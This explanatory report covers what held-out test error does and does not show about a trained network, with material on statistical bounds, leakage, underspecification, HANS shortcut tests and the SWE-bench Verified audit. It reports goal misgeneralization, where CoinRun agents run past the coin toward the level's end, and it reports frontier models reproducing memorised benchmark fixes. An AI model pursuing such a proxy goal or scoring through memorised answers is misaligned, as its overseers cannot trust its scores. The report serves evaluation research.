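# Testing what a trained neural network has learned beyond its error on a held-out test set

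## What does error on a held-out test set measure?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a line of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Engineers collect examples of inputs with the right outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs mostly match. The network often works very well, but nobody wrote its rule by hand, so there is no readable account of what it computes. To judge it, engineers usually keep some examples out of training, run the network on them and count the mistakes. Most published claims about how good a network is are based on this kind of count.

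A low error count on the test set does not show whether the network has learned the function its designers wanted. To find out, researchers also pick inputs that would expose a particular wrong rule, extract a simpler machine that behaves like the network, test how well the network learns new tasks, inspect its internals, or prove statements about it. Each method addresses a question that the error count leaves open, so this report starts with the count.

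### From weights to a score

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes a network as a graph of simple units called neurons, which are arranged in layers in the simplest designs. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. The architecture specifies the number of neurons and the connections between them but not the weights, so it defines a family of functions. Choosing the weights selects one function from that family.

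Training searches that family using a loss function, which penalizes each output according to how far it is from the right one. The simplest, the 0-1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The search usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how the average loss on the training examples would change if each weight moved slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The 0-1 loss has no useful slope, so training uses a smoother loss and engineers count right and wrong answers afterwards. In fine-tuning, engineers take a trained network and train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

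A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a network can memorise them. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a machine that stores every training example and looks up the answer. It makes no errors on the training data but has to guess at anything new. Engineers therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to make choices that training doesn't, such as the number of layers or when to stop, and are supposed to leave the test set alone until the end.

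A few terms make it possible to state what the test then measures. The input domain is the set of all inputs the network could receive. The intended function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the designers want on that whole domain, and the learned function, f, is the mapping the trained network actually computes. The test distribution is the probability distribution from which the engineers draw their test examples. The population error is the expected loss over that distribution:

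population error = E[loss(f(x), y)], for an input x and right answer y drawn from the test distribution

With the 0-1 loss this is simply the probability that the network gets a fresh example wrong. Nobody can calculate it exactly without knowing the whole distribution. The test error estimates it, by averaging the loss over the n held-out examples:

test error = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

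Suppose a network must decide whether a string of 40 round brackets is balanced, meaning that all its brackets pair off, each opening bracket with a later closing one. There are 2⁴⁰ such strings to classify, about 1.1 trillion. If engineers choose a way of generating strings, test the network on 10,000 of them, and find 200 wrong answers, the test error is 2%.

### How close the estimate comes

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 puts a limit on how misleading that 2% can be. For any loss between 0 and 1, and any margin t above zero,

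P(|test error − population error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a 95% guarantee. Then 2nt² equals the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.69. With n = 10,000, t² is about 0.000184 and t is about 0.0136. So at least 95% of test sets of 10,000 independent examples would give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the population error. Halving this margin takes four times as many examples.

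*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the bound by fixing the classifier before drawing the test data. Each test example is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the population error, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n tosses is likely to stray from that probability. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights or the size of the input domain, so ten thousand strings out of 1.1 trillion are enough, just as a poll of a few thousand voters can be enough for a large country.

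Hoeffding's margin is also conservative, because it has to hold at every error rate. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses a tighter calculation for right-or-wrong answers, which gives a margin of at most 1 percentage point either way with 10,000 examples. This margin shrinks as the error rate approaches zero, and is roughly 0.3 points at an error rate of 2%.

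### What has to hold

The bound is mathematically sound, but it applies only under certain conditions, and four of them matter in practice. The test examples have to be independent draws. They have to come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will meet in use. Their labels have to be correct, because otherwise the score counts agreement with wrong labels as correct. And nobody can have used the test set to train or choose the network. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, group a similar list (a model independent of the data, independent and identically distributed samples, enough of them) under internal validity and treat it as the minimum for reading a benchmark score as an estimate of expected error. Wider claims, about "image classification" in general or about usefulness in a power station, need further assumptions.

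Examples can easily fail to be independent. Suppose a hospital's archive holds several X-rays of each patient and an engineer splits the images at random. The same patients then appear in both the training and test sets, and a network that has partly memorised them seems better at recognising disease than it is. This is called leakage, which means that the network receives information in training that it would not have in real use. Related examples also reduce the amount of information in a test set. If images come in groups of four that the network always gets right or wrong together, 10,000 of them carry no more information than 2,500 independent ones, and Hoeffding's margin doubles to 2.7 percentage points. Weather data have the same problem, since one hour resembles the next. WeatherBench, a benchmark for forecasting models, therefore splits its data by time, as Freiesleben and Zezulka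 describe, and by default tests on the most recent year.

Reuse of the test set is the violation that theorists have studied most. If engineers fix k networks in advance and test them all, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than t is at most 2k exp(−2nt²). That is a mild price. For a thousand networks and 10,000 examples the 95% margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. But the calculation breaks down once people look at earlier scores before they build the next network, because the new network then depends on the test data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly this can go with an attack on a competition leaderboard that involves no learning whatever:

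- Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers. By luck, some score slightly better than half.
- Keep those lists and throw the others away.
- For each test example, submit the majority answer of the lists that remain.

Each surviving list matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. After k submissions against n labels, the leaderboard error falls below 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n). In their experiment, the leaderboard used 4,000 labels, and another 8,000 were kept separate. The final submission did no better than random guessing on those 8,000. Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, which limits the feedback available to the attack.

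Actual competitors seem to do much less damage by reusing a test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the public and final rankings of over a hundred Kaggle competitions. The final rankings use data that is tested on only once, and the paper reports little evidence that reuse does serious harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes one possible reason, which is that people's models resemble one another, so a thousand submissions give far fewer than a thousand independent chances to score well by luck. Selective reporting can still distort a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, and finds that some companies could test several variants in private and submit only the one they preferred. In its simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

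Recht and colleagues tested whether repeated use of ImageNet's test set had inflated accuracy scores. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had tuned their models for almost a decade. They built a new test set using photographs from the same website and period, and gave the labellers the same instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, and the best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The team attributed the drop to something other than reuse.

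Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts: overfitting to the old test set, random sampling error in the new one, and a difference between the two distributions. Sampling error could account for about a point. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed, which leaves the difference in distributions. When the team kept only the easiest new photographs, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels. Although the team tried harder to match the original distribution than most users who deploy a network in a new setting, the remaining mismatch still lowered accuracy by ten points.

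### Faulty grading and the SWE-bench Verified audit

The remaining condition concerns the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, but Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the photographs have several plausible labels. For example, a network that answers "street sign" for a photograph of a dog on a street may be marked wrong even if the photograph also shows a street sign.

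Program code seems easier to grade, since one can run it. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of AI systems on software engineering, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which counts only if it passes tests that the system was not given. OpenAI built the collection in 2024 by having three experts screen each of 1,699 earlier problems and keeping 500.

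In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8% the tests checked for behavior that the problem description did not ask for. One such problem described only one of three bugs, but its tests covered all three. The other 5.1% had various other defects.

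The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard cases that the auditors picked. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Nobody audited the other 362 for this report.

The audit also found leakage. The problems and their solutions are public, and large models train on public code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem texts, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software introduced it.

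These faults push in opposite directions. Tests that reject good fixes make the error look too high, and remembered answers make it look too low. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and no one can work out from those two figures how much of the gain was skill. Hoeffding's margin for 500 examples is 6.1 points in any case. (A comparison of two systems on the same problems can be more precise than that, but not by an amount anyone can read off the scores.)

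Since OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, its audit was unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests that accept a wrong fix. OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken, and human reviewers judged that in 9.4% the tests check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Epoch AI, a research institute, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

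### Where the errors lie

Suppose that all four conditions hold, and that the bracket network trains for longer and its test error falls from 2% to 0.5%, from 200 wrong answers in 10,000 to 50. Chance cannot explain a drop of that size, but the drop does not by itself show that the network is getting closer to the intended function.

A network trained to recognize balanced strings of brackets may be approaching a function other than the intended one. For example, it might learn to accept any string with as many opening as closing brackets. This rule accepts every balanced string and rejects most others. It fails only on strings that have equal numbers of each bracket in a bad order, such as those that begin with a closing bracket. If 1 test string in 200 is of that kind, a network that had learned exactly this rule, and would never improve on it, would have a test error of about 0.5%. So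 would a network that was approaching the intended function but still made scattered mistakes, and the two error curves would be the same. Average error is the total probability of the inputs the network gets wrong, so it doesn't show which inputs those are.

The difference matters when the inputs change. About 12% of all 2⁴⁰ strings of 40 brackets have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an invalid order, so if every string were equally likely, the counting rule would be wrong 12% of the time instead of 0.5%. Inputs with zero probability under the test distribution don't affect the average, whatever the network does with them.

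An engineer could read through the 50 errors and, in this case, would probably spot the pattern. But patterns are seldom so plain in photographs or text, and a failure rarer than one in 10,000 may well not appear among 10,000 test examples. The same training recipe can also produce many networks that have equal test error but behave differently outside the test set. Researchers call this underspecification.

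In weather forecasting, the neural network GraphCast was the first machine-learning model to beat the leading conventional system on several of WeatherBench's main measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that such models often produce blurred forecasts at longer range, because smoothing helps keep the average error low, and that the usual scores penalise mistakes about storms and other rare events too lightly. An energy planner or a coastguard might therefore prefer a model with a worse average error.

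### Three senses of "has learned the intended function"

People who ask whether a network has really learned something can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

People who ask whether a network has learned a function may be asking about behaviour, meaning whether the network gives the same output as the intended function on every input in the domain. A single input on which the two differ is enough to refute this. Test error bears more directly on behaviour than on anything else, but it measures only how likely the two are to differ on an input drawn from one distribution, so even a test error of zero does not establish that they agree on every input.

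The designers may be asking about mechanism, meaning whether the network reaches its outputs by the intended computation. For brackets, the natural method is to keep a running depth, add one for each opening bracket, subtract one for each closing bracket, and accept if the depth never drops below zero and ends there. A table with 1.1 trillion stored answers would match this method on every string of 40 without computing a depth. It would have no entry for a string of 42, where the running depth still works. The demand is stricter if the designers describe the computation in more detail. Deleting neighbouring pairs "()" until none remain also gives the right answer every time, and the designers have to decide whether a network that did this would count as having learned the intended method. The distinction between outputs and mechanism is close to Schlangen's distinction between a task's description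 and the examples that stand in for it, which Freiesleben and Zezulka take up. Many different computations fit the examples in a benchmark.

Or they may be asking about transfer, whether the network has learned something that carries over to new tasks. One could fine-tune the bracket network to find the partner of a given bracket and see how many examples it needs. It might need few if it already tracks depth. The lookup table behaves perfectly on the original task but would have to learn the new one from scratch, while a network that misjudges the occasional string could still learn it quickly.

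## How can networks with the same test error have learned different functions?

Many functions can agree on every input in a test set and differ on other inputs. For example, a network that reads 20 bits and answers yes or no has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A function on these inputs is a list of that many answers, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions. If the network gets 10,000 test inputs right, that fixes 10,000 answers in the list. Each of the other 1,038,576 answers can be yes or no, so 2^1,038,576 functions have the same perfect score, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

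This does not contradict Hoeffding's bound. Most of those functions are wrong on about half of the untested inputs, but any such function chosen before the test was drawn would have had about a 1 in 2^10,000 chance of passing. A perfect score on 10,000 random draws from the whole domain is therefore good evidence that the network is wrong on no more than about 300 of the million inputs. The score gives no evidence of which inputs those are, and there are more than 10^1,000 ways to choose 300 of them.

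Inductive biases determine what a network does on inputs the test doesn't cover. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines them as the properties of a learning algorithm that determine which model it returns for a given dataset. They include the architecture, the starting weights, the order of the training examples and the size of each gradient step. Networks need some bias to generalise, because without it there would be no basis for choosing one answer over another on a new input. However, engineers rarely know in advance which functions these biases make more likely.

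Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, use a thought experiment to show how different functions can get the same test score. Someone in a foreign country learns the local word for "fire truck" from pictures, and every picture of a fire truck also has a small horizontal blue line in it. The word could mean "fire truck", "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or "line". If the test pictures of fire trucks have the same blue line, all four guesses score 100%. A learner who settled on "horizontal blue line" would miss every fire truck if the line were erased, while one who settled on "line" would still score 100% if it were turned green.

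Thesing and colleagues call a rule g a false structure if it gives the same answer as the intended rule f on every input in some set, such as the training set, and a different answer somewhere outside it. (Their full definition also requires that the two rules define each category differently.) By the counting argument, there are a huge number of false structures. They make the stronger conjecture that training forces networks to learn false structures, because these are simpler than the intended rule and so easier to learn. As evidence, they cite networks that change their answer when one pixel changes. These cases suggest that the learned function differs from the one people use, but they don't establish that simplicity is the reason.

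### Structural failures and underspecified failures

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this problem in systems close to practical use. They treat the architecture, the training data, the training procedure and the check on held-out examples as one pipeline. They write F* for the set of all networks that the pipeline could return with nearly the same, near-optimal population error. If F* has many members, the pipeline is underspecified. Even if one member computes the intended function, the pipeline may return another, because it selects by a score that is nearly the same for both.

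Some networks fail outside the test distribution for a different reason, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. In these cases, no network can reach the best test score without using a spurious feature, one that predicts the right answer in the training data but not when the network is deployed. They cite a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would be less accurate on the test. When deployed, the network would be helping to make the diagnosis, so the lesions wouldn't be marked yet.

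In an underspecified failure, a network can get the best score using only the relevant features, but it can also do so using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test distribution but isn't the intended one. The test score can't distinguish these networks. D'Amour and colleagues connect this to what Geirhos and colleagues (2020) call shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that apparently arbitrary details, such as the optimisation procedure, can make some rules easier to learn than others.

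Removing a structural failure lowers accuracy on the test distribution, but removing one caused by underspecification need not. D'Amour and colleagues give a preliminary example, a network that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's condition. When they removed the time stamps and trained again, the test score stayed the same.

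A standard model of epidemics has the same problem, and there one can follow the arithmetic. If β is the rate of transmission, D the average number of days for which a person stays infectious, S the number of people still susceptible and N the population, then the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so the susceptible fraction S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the length of the illness in days. The early data can be used to estimate only that difference, not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.45 and D = 4 and with β = 0.25 and D = 20, so both pairs fit the first weeks equally well. But the model predicts that about 12% of the population will be infected at once at the peak of the four-day illness, and about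 48% at the peak of the twenty-day one. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the fitted pair depended on the starting value of D.

### Changing only the random seed

Nobody can list the members of F* for a large network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. They trained the same pipeline several times with only small changes, often just a different random seed. The seed is the number that determines the random starting weights and other chance elements of training. They checked that the test scores were nearly equal and then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to check one required behaviour.

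One case study used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet with different random seeds and everything else the same. The copies were tested on the usual held-out photographs, on strongly distorted versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The standard deviation in this table measures how far a typical copy's result was from the average.

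| Images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' test errors were all close to 24.1%, but their errors on pixelated photographs were spread more than twenty times as widely. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on the undistorted photographs and its accuracy on the distorted ones, so an engineer who chose the copy with the best test score would have had little reason to expect it to do best on pixelated photographs. Similarly, the accuracy of a larger network, pre-trained on some 300 million images, varied by 0.1 percentage points on the usual test and 1.9 points when the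 contrast changed, although the team also varied how it drew that network's starting weights.

The copies also differed on the ordinary test, where two copies typically gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet photographs even though their error rates were almost identical. They disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is expected, because networks that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers.

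Small spreads should be interpreted with caution because some of the variation between seeds comes from the particular examples in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT, a language network from Google, on a task with a small test set. The measured error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the population error was only 0.21. For a larger version of BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the measured spread reflected real differences in error. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in their results with what they would expect if errors were distributed among the copies at random. The ObjectNet spread was small but still larger than this. Among ten networks that classify skin conditions, the spread was probably more than chance for one skin type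 and consistent with chance for another.

Their language study also varied only the seeds. The team pre-trained five copies of the larger BERT by having them fill in missing words in a large body of text. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times on pronoun resolution, the task of deciding which of two people a "he" or "she" refers to. All 100 resulting networks had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%.

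The stress test used sentences in which one of the two candidates is a person with a named occupation. The wording settles the answer, but a network could also use the gender that people associate with the occupation. The team measured how much each network's preference for the occupation changed with the gender of the pronoun, and correlated this with the percentage of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. A network that made no use of gender would show a correlation of about zero. The correlations for the 100 networks ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research on several different types of model had found values from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the design. Accuracy on the original task had almost no relation to this correlation (a rank correlation of 0.08), so the networks didn't need the stereotype to score well, and this looks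 like an underspecified failure.

### HANS and 100 copies of BERT

Language researchers had already built a test around some specific shortcuts. In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A widely used training collection for this task is called MNLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on it were using three crude rules, each of which answers "implies" on the basis of the words alone:

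- Lexical overlap: every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The rule wrongly concludes from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.
- Subsequence: the second sentence appears in the first as an unbroken run of words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.
- Constituent: the second sentence is a complete grammatical part of the first. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "the artist slept" but doesn't imply it.

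The training data favour these rules. When the lexical overlap rule applies in MNLI's training set, it gives the right answer for 2,158 examples and the wrong one for 261, so it is right about 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks. A network could get those right by adding another crude rule, based on negation.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether networks rely on the three rules. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They used common words and avoided implausible sentences. A network that relies on one of the rules would score near 100% on the examples where that rule is right and near 0% on those where it is wrong, while guessing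 would give 50% on both. They tested four networks, including BERT. All four did well on MNLI and almost perfectly on the HANS examples where the rules are right, but they mostly scored below 10% on the examples where the rules are wrong. The networks improved when the team added HANS-like examples to the training data, which suggests that the failures came at least partly from the original data and not only from limits on what the networks could compute.

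These results came from single networks. To find out how much they depended on chance, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On 9,815 held-out MNLI examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average, and all 100 answered 6,526 of them correctly.

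On the HANS examples where the lexical overlap rule gives the wrong answer, the networks' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. When the two sentences swapped subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor"), the worst network got none right and the best got 66%. The widest range, 4% to 76%, was on sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists". Each of these groups has 1,000 examples, so the choice of examples can't account for differences this large. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment, also varying the pre-training seed, and found the same instability. Across their 100 networks, the rank correlation between accuracy on MNLI and on HANS was 0.07.

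McCoy and colleagues explain the variation by the shape of the loss. The average loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss there. Gradient descent moves downhill, so if the landscape has many basins of about the same depth, small chance differences at the start determine which one it ends in. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that supports part of this account. They found that the copies that did relatively well on lexical overlap lie in separate basins from the copies that failed.

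The 100 copies hardly varied on some parts of HANS. For passive sentences such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", where the question was whether the student stopped the doctor, none got more than 4% right. Retraining with new seeds reveals a choice between rules only if different runs learn different ones. When the bias is strong enough to push every run towards the same wrong rule, the copies agree with one another, and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their own method as conservative.

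### The CoinRun agent

A computer game provides a clearer case of a bias that all runs share. Reinforcement learning trains a network, called an agent, without labelled examples. The agent chooses actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to increase that reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

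The agents learned to reach the end of new levels with the coin in its usual place, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown few failures. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They saw the same behaviour with several seeds. They call this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from cases where an agent stops playing well.

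At least two rules could explain the agent's behavior. It might have learned to go to the wall, where the coin usually was, or just to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. Training had also produced a critic, a second component that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall and did not clearly change when a coin was visible. The two components had therefore learned different rules from the same reward, and neither rule was about the coin.

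Someone looking only at the score could easily have missed this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that reached the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was no longer always at the end. A baseline agent reached it in 55.50%, since an agent moving right will often hit the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the remaining 3.63 points may come from better avoidance of lava and monsters. In the same levels, the trained agent kept going past coins it had missed.

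In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training mazes favoured colour over shape, because the only target was both yellow and a line. The preference came from the agent's inductive bias, and without further instructions it isn't clear whether the gem or the line was the correct choice.

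More varied training data can remove the ambiguity. When the team put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze with cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a growing region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Someone also has to suspect a shortcut before they can add examples that rule it out.

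### How often test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Most of these examples come from researchers who designed inputs to make networks fail or disagree. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied a wide range of changes in the data and found results much more favourable to the ordinary test. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and measured each model's accuracy on the test distribution and on a different one. Theory offered little guidance on how the two accuracies would be related, because the known bounds limit the gap between them only by a measure of how far apart the distributions are, and the accuracies could vary almost freely within that limit.

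In practice they mostly fell along a line. Miller and colleagues rescaled accuracies with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2. On that scale,

probit(accuracy under shift) ≈ a × probit(accuracy on the test distribution) + b

where a and b depend on the pair of distributions. They report R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. For 219 models on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs, R² was 0.996. For satellite images taken several years after the training images, it was 0.984 across 162 models. Changing the size of a network, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but seldom off it. If this held everywhere, engineers could improve accuracy under shift just by lowering the test error.

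Miller and colleagues report exceptions to the linear relation between accuracy on the test distribution and accuracy on data from other distributions. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, R² was 0.881 for pre-trained networks but only 0.536 for networks trained from scratch. Adding random noise to small photographs also broke the pattern. The widest scatter came from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the network has to detect tumours. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the test distribution, accuracy on images from a hospital outside the training set ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The scatter remained after averaging each design over ten training runs, so differences in random seed alone don't explain it.

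Teney and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, accuracy on the test distribution is not a reliable way to choose a network for other data, and they explicitly reject suggestions to the contrary. Their method produces equally accurate networks that work differently. They train several networks together and calculate each one's input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most. They then add a penalty to the loss, equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair:

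penalty = cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

A penalty that is zero when the networks' gradients are at right angles pushes the networks to respond to different features. A second penalty keeps the gradients close to the ways real images vary, because the networks could otherwise satisfy the first penalty by differing only on meaningless noise. On questions about photographs, three of the networks gave the same answers to most training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the picture.

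Teney and colleagues built these networks deliberately, and ordinary training might seldom produce anything like them. Their experiment shows that networks with equal accuracy can use different features, but not how common such differences are in practice. The Camelyon17 results are better evidence of how common they are, because those models came from ordinary training.

The line can also be reconciled with the spread between seeds, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose test accuracies varied widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared networks whose test accuracies were almost equal. Suppose the line's predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points across all the models, and individual models scatter around those predictions with a standard deviation of 2 points. R² is then 400/404, or 0.99. But the line predicts the same value for all models with identical test accuracy,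 so the full 2-point scatter remains among them, which is about the spread D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated photographs.

An engineer choosing between networks with 70% and 90% test accuracy can therefore reasonably expect the second to do better on new data too, provided the change in distribution resembles one for which somebody has measured a line. The correlation is a poor guide for choosing between networks at 90.0% and 90.1%. Predicting accuracy on the new distribution also requires labelled examples from it, because a and b have to be measured.

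A high correlation also doesn't show that the networks have learned the intended function. If the new photographs of fire trucks also had blue lines, classifiers that detected only blue lines would keep their high accuracy, and the better line detectors would still score higher. The correlation depends on whether the shortcut still works on the new data. In D'Amour and colleagues' 100 language networks, accuracy on MNLI had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with accuracy on sentences containing spelling mistakes, but only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS.

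## How much do more test inputs show when the input domain is large?

Testing can fully determine what a network does if its input domain is small. A computer that evaluates a billion inputs a second can run the 20-bit network from the previous section on every possible input in about a millisecond. If every answer matches the intended function, the network will behave as its designers want on any mix of inputs it receives in use, because the test covered the whole domain rather than a sample.

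To test every input, an engineer needs the right answer for each one, which usually means having another program that computes the intended function. Passing such a test also doesn't show how the network computes its answers, since a table of stored answers would pass too. The main obstacle is the number of inputs, which doubles with each extra input bit.

| Input domain | Number of inputs | Time at a billion a second |
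|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
| 40 bits, or 40 brackets | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ years |
| 28-by-28 greyscale images | 10^1,888 | more than 10^1,871 years |

Trying every 100-bit input would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle inputs only ten bits longer in the same time. The images in the last row have the format of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each has 784 pixels in 256 possible shades, so there are 256^784 possible images. Most of them are random speckle, and the designers of a digit reader may not care how it classifies those. But there are also far too many images that do look like digits to try them all, and nobody has a list of them.

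### What a run without errors establishes

For larger domains engineers have to sample. Suppose they run n independent tests and see no failures. If the network fails on a random input with probability p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

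p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. If a network has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A network with a higher failure rate would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time.

Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore give a bound of 0.03%, much tighter than the 1.4 percentage points from Hoeffding's bound. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million such tests, and one in a billion takes 3 billion. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

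Consider a network that reads 100 bits and is right except when 20 particular bits take one particular pattern. A uniform random input has that pattern with probability 1/2²⁰, so the network fails on about one input in a million. The chance that 10,000 random tests expose the fault is

1 − (1 − 1/2²⁰)^10,000 ≈ 0.0095

or about 1%. Three million tests would expose it with a probability of about 94%. The other 80 bits can be anything, so there are 2⁸⁰ inputs on which the network fails, about 10²⁴ of them, and a test of ordinary size will probably miss them all.

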